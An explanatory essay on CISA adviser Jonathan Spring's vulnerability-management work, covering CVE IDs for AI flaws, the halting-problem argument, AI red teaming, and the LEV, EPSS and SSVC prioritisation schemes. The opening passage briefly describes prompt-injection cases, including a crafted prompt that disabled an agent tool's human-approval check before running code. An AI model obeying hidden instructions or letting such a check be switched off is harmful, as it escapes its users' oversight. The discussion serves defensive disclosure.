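Prompt injection shows how the division works. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the developer. The general problem has a CWE category, which the *Common Weakness Enumeration* from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, traces to a submission in June 2024. Particular cases get CVE IDs. CIRCL lists one from February 2025 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, where prompt injection could expose the contents of a private discussion. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists another,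 from August 2026, in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. The software was supposed to ask a person before running code, but a crafted prompt could turn off that check. Both products had an owner, and users could install a fixed version.

The analysts who objected in 2020 have therefore largely got what they wanted, but as a result, a flaw in the model's own behaviour, which no application can fully patch, often has no common identifier. Spring called for CVE IDs for AI in 2023, after moving to CISA. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a separate system for reporting AI flaws, argues that ordinary disclosure fits them badly because it is hard to say exactly when someone has exploited a model, and because one flaw can affect several companies' models at once.

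By summer 2026, much of the discussion had moved to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on the subject on 30 July, and more than 700 people registered. Daniel Larson of CISA said there that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE ID. Other speakers worried about how to choose what to fix first. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign IDs to the flaws they discover. It recommends that the companies have their models attempt an SSVC analysis of each flaw.

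## What has Spring done at CISA?

Spring started at CISA as a cybersecurity specialist. He was a Senior Technical Advisor by August 2023 and Deputy Chief AI Officer by November 2024. An undated CISA biography gives his advisor title as "Senior Technical Advisor for Security at Scale" and describes the job as producing reliable evidence for policy on vulnerability management, machine learning and threat intelligence. The chief AI officer was Lisa Einstein, the first person CISA appointed to that post.

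Einstein left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency had also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. It is unclear whether Spring is still the deputy, or still at CISA. The latest dated document that places him there is a paper from 19 May 2025, which lists his division but not his title.

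### Will the vulnerabilities ever run out?

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) uses a theorem of Alan Turing's to argue that there is always another vulnerability to find in any modern software. The security writer Dan Geer, by contrast, thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for someone to corner the world market in them. If a program contains only a few undiscovered vulnerabilities, it makes sense to pay people to find them all.

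Turing described an imaginary computer with a finite set of instructions and an endless paper tape to read from and write on. Some programs on such a machine finish and others run forever. Determining which is called the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it for every program and every input. Suppose a program H could. Then somebody could build a second program, H′, which takes a program's code, uses H to predict whether that program finishes when given its own code, and does the opposite. If H predicts that the program finishes, H′ runs forever; otherwise, H′ finishes. When H′ is given its own code, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

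To connect this to security, Spring imagines a function v(m, n, i) that equals 1 if state i of program m, started with input n, is secure, and 2 if it is not. Defining v for every state requires knowing how many states the program goes through, which is finite if the program finishes and infinite if it runs forever. So anyone who could compute v could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

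Someone could still write such a function for a single program after watching it finish. Spring points out that this amounts to declaring a security policy, and that policies differ. A domain name server that answers strangers' queries may be working as intended at one company and be a vulnerability at another.

Spring concludes more from the theorem than it supports. It rules out a general method for finding every vulnerability in every program, but it doesn't show that every program has one left. A short program that prints the date may well have none. The theorem does imply that the owner of a large program can rarely be sure of having found the last one, which is enough to support Spring's practical advice.

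Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle somebody could check every state. Spring replies that a program connected to a network or a keyboard can go on receiving input indefinitely, which makes the endless tape the better model. He also considers a program cut off from the world, with 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory to use. The number of possible states is

256^3,500,000,000 ≈ 10^8,428,839,878

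whereas a search through 10^77 possibilities is already hard enough to keep an encryption key safe. A mathematical proof can cover a great many states at once, and Spring accepts that proofs work well against particular kinds of flaw. But even if one reduced every kilobyte of memory to a single statement, about 10^1,028,912 combinations of statements would remain.

Spring therefore advises organisations to spend on distributing patches quickly and on networks that keep working when part of them fails, while still writing careful code. Speed matters because attackers study each patch to learn what it fixes, then attack those who haven't installed it. Punishing attackers would not reduce the supply of vulnerabilities, because they only find vulnerabilities that already exist.

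He also raises the more drastic possibility of writing software in deliberately limited languages, so that programmers can prove more about it. Researchers in a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did this for aviation software, which led to a working Boeing prototype helicopter. Even this approach wouldn't help with design flaws, where a program correctly carries out a bad design, and Spring leaves them out of the analysis.

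### AI as ordinary software

In August 2023, Spring wrote his first CISA post on AI, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, with Christine Lai, the agency's AI security lead. They argue that AI is a type of software and that its makers should start with the security practices other software makers already use. Secure by Design is CISA's principle that software makers should build security in from the start and not leave it to customers. Products should arrive secure, with little or no extra setup or cost.

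Some of Lai and Spring's advice is mundane. A program that opens an AI model's file should prevent the file from running hidden code. Companies should include models and their training data in the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, and should use CVE IDs. They don't say whether an ID should go to an algorithm, a trained model or the application around it, a question Spring and his colleagues had left open in 2020.

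They accept that AI has security problems of its own, such as inputs designed to fool a model, but think these matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. For example, someone who wants security cameras to miss an intruder could design a T-shirt that fools the model, but it may be easier to break into the server through a well-known flaw and change what the software reports.

That seems right for a model on a badly maintained server, but less so when the attacker only has to supply an input. Someone can mislead a self-driving car by putting stickers on the road, without access to the car's computer, and instructions hidden in an email can mislead a language model on a fully patched machine. Systems like these need attention to ordinary security and AI security at the same time.

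In January 2024 Spring presented the argument at a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government. One slide in Spring and Stanley (2024), *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI*, is titled "Generative AI is Software".

The talk also described a way to help enforce the idea. CISA was preparing a form on which the government's software suppliers would attest that they followed practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. NIST was considering adding practices for generative AI to the framework, and Spring and Martin Stanley wanted the form to include them. AI companies selling to the government would then have to make the same kind of attestation as other software suppliers.

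### Red teaming as software testing

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. In *AI Red Teaming*, published in November 2024, Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, a strategic advisor at CISA, defined AI red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI. They treat it as one part of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) for AI, and they treat AI TEVV as one part of software TEVV. Engineers have practised software TEVV for more than 40 years. If Spring and Bawa are right, a company can adapt its existing software testing process and doesn't need a separate one for AI.

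Spring and Bawa answer several reasons people give for thinking AI is different. They argue that having to worry about safety as well as security doesn't set AI testers apart, because software has been able to kill people for decades. In 1986 flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors can appear unpredictably, which makes them hard to reproduce and fix.

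Spring and Bawa also dispute the claim that AI in particular needs testing for accuracy in unfamiliar situations. They say automatic braking software has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians whether or not it contains any AI.

Spring and Bawa's reply about randomness is weaker. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so testers need many attempts to find bad behaviour. They respond that all software is "fundamentally probabilistic", citing Rice's theorem and a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX that let an attacker take total control by changing as little as one byte of input.

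These examples show that ordinary software is hard to predict, but not that it is random. Rice's theorem is about what one can prove in general, not about chance. Once engineers correct the NGINX flaw, that attack stops working. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in a thousand attempts, there may be no line of code to correct, and a tester who tries a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Race conditions are a better comparison because they can appear on one run and not the next. Spring and Bawa allow for differences in tools and techniques, and the need for repeated trials could be one of them. But that need affects how much testing costs and what a clean result means.

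Technical tests can also miss failures that come from how people use a system. A hospital might install a diagnostic model that passes every test, then find that its doctors have stopped checking the model's answers. Spring had similarly noted in the 2023 paper that software without a coding flaw can still do the wrong thing in a setting its designers didn't consider. Validation, the part of TEVV that tests whether a system suits its purpose, could cover such failures if testers watched people using the model.

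CISA's own role was mostly technical. It offered penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and had begun receiving requests to test large language models. It also worked with NIST on standards for AI security testing and was a founding member of a task force, led by NIST's AI Safety Institute, on testing advanced models for national security risks.

### Which flaws have attackers already used?

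If new vulnerabilities never stop arriving, defenders have to choose which to fix first. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) cite research showing that companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities a month and that only about 5% are ever exploited, so companies could keep up if they knew which ones to fix. Peter Mell did this work at NIST, which published the paper after he had left.

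One of defenders' two main sources of help was the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a machine-learning model. Each day, it estimates the probability that somebody will observe attackers exploiting each CVE ID's vulnerability in the next 30 days. Its makers left out whether attackers had exploited a vulnerability before, because they found that including this made the model worse at spotting new targets. EPSS therefore scores vulnerabilities that attackers have already used too low. Spring had been sceptical of the system in a 2022 post called "Probably Don't Rely on EPSS Yet".

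The other source is lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's list had 1,228 entries in December 2024, when there were about 260,000 CVE IDs. It covers only flaws that matter to the government or critical infrastructure and that have a fix or workaround, so it could not include every exploited vulnerability. But the people who kept such lists had no way to estimate how many entries were missing.

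Mell and Spring proposed Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which uses old EPSS scores to estimate the probability that somebody has already seen attackers exploit a vulnerability. The formula is

LEV(v, d₀, dₙ) ≥ 1 − ∏ (1 − epss(v, dᵢ) × weight(dᵢ, dₙ, 30))

Here v is the vulnerability, d₀ is the date of its first EPSS score and dₙ is usually today. The dates dᵢ run from d₀ in steps of 30 days. The weight is 1 for a full 30-day period and the number of days divided by 30 for a shorter last period. Each bracket is the chance that nobody saw an attack in that period. Multiplying the brackets (∏) gives the chance that nobody saw one in any period, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that somebody did.

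For example, CVE-2023-1730 is a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for WordPress websites. By December 2024 it had been public for 20 periods. Its score was zero for the first three, peaked at 0.16 and then stayed around 0.05. The last score was 0.08, which the formula reduced to about 0.06 because only 21 days of that period had passed. The calculation runs

1 − (1.00 × 1.00 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.94 × … × 0.94) ≈ 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

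So a flaw that never looked urgent in any one month had a 70% chance of having been exploited at some point.

Adding up the LEV values of many vulnerabilities gives the number that attackers should have exploited by now. Mell and Spring did this for 16 January 2025, with four different starting dates:

| CVE IDs published since | Number | Expected exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
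| 4 February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| 14 April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
| The beginning | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

They note that the second row agrees with the earlier estimate of 5%, and that attackers have had longer to exploit older flaws. They warn that the later rows rely on older, less accurate versions of EPSS. That problem may affect the second row too. The 28,315 vulnerabilities it adds to those in the first row have an expected rate of about 12%, roughly eight times the rate for the newer ones. An extra year or so of exposure seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the agreement with 5% could be partly coincidence.

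Several hundred vulnerabilities had a LEV close to 1, and many of these were missing from the KEV lists that Mell and Spring checked. But LEV could not replace a KEV list. Even the full set of vulnerabilities with a LEV above 0.1 included no more than 60% of the entries in CISA's KEV list. Most vulnerabilities have a very low LEV, but there are so many of them that attackers will still exploit a fair number, and LEV can estimate that number but cannot identify the specific vulnerabilities.

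Nobody knows how accurate LEV is. Testing it would require data on when attackers first exploited each vulnerability. That data is not public, and NIST asked companies to share theirs. EPSS counts attempted attacks, including failed ones, so a vulnerability that attackers often try and fail to exploit can get a high LEV.

Infosecurity Europe's *Vulnerability Management* lists several concerns from a critic named Madden, including that LEV treats exploitation events as independent when they may be related. Mell and Spring had warned that wrongly assuming independence could magnify small errors. If the true chance of exploitation were 1% a month but EPSS kept putting it at 5%, LEV would be 64% after 20 months, when the right answer is 18%. The "≥" in the formula presents LEV as a minimum, but that holds only if the EPSS scores are not too high.

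Mell and Spring also suggest a combined score, which is the highest of EPSS, LEV and a value of 1 for anything on a KEV list. They first change the goal to include fixing vulnerabilities that attackers have used in the past, and the value of 1 makes sense for that goal. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* calls this value "fundamentally flawed", because attackers who used a vulnerability once may not use it again in the next 30 days. That criticism is fair if the combined score is read as a forecast.

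*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) raises doubts about the EPSS scores LEV depends on. Fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA added them. Low scores are the smaller problem for LEV, because it can build up from them, as it did for SupportCandy. The bigger problem is that 22.4% had no EPSS score before the first known attack, so LEV could not have flagged them in time.

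### Deadlines for federal agencies

CISA now uses SSVC, the decision method Spring helped create at CERT/CC, to set patching deadlines. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal agencies to fix certain vulnerabilities first (CISA, 2026). CISA warned that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. CISA's notice doesn't mention Spring.

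An agency answers four questions. Is the vulnerability on CISA's KEV list? Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network? Can an attacker automate the attack? Would the attacker gain partial or total control? CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for every combination of answers. These are the ones for some flaws that would give an attacker total control:

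| On the KEV list | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days |
| No | No | No | The next major upgrade |

The deadline can change when the facts change, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. If an agency takes the system in the second row off the internet, the system moves to the third row and the deadline becomes 60 days.

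Somebody still has to answer the questions for each new flaw. CISA publishes SSVC assessments, but they covered 45.8% of CVE IDs when the directive came out, according to Garrity in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own assessments. For CVE IDs that CISA hasn't assessed, an agency has to buy the answers or work out for itself whether an attack can be automated and how much control it would give the attacker.
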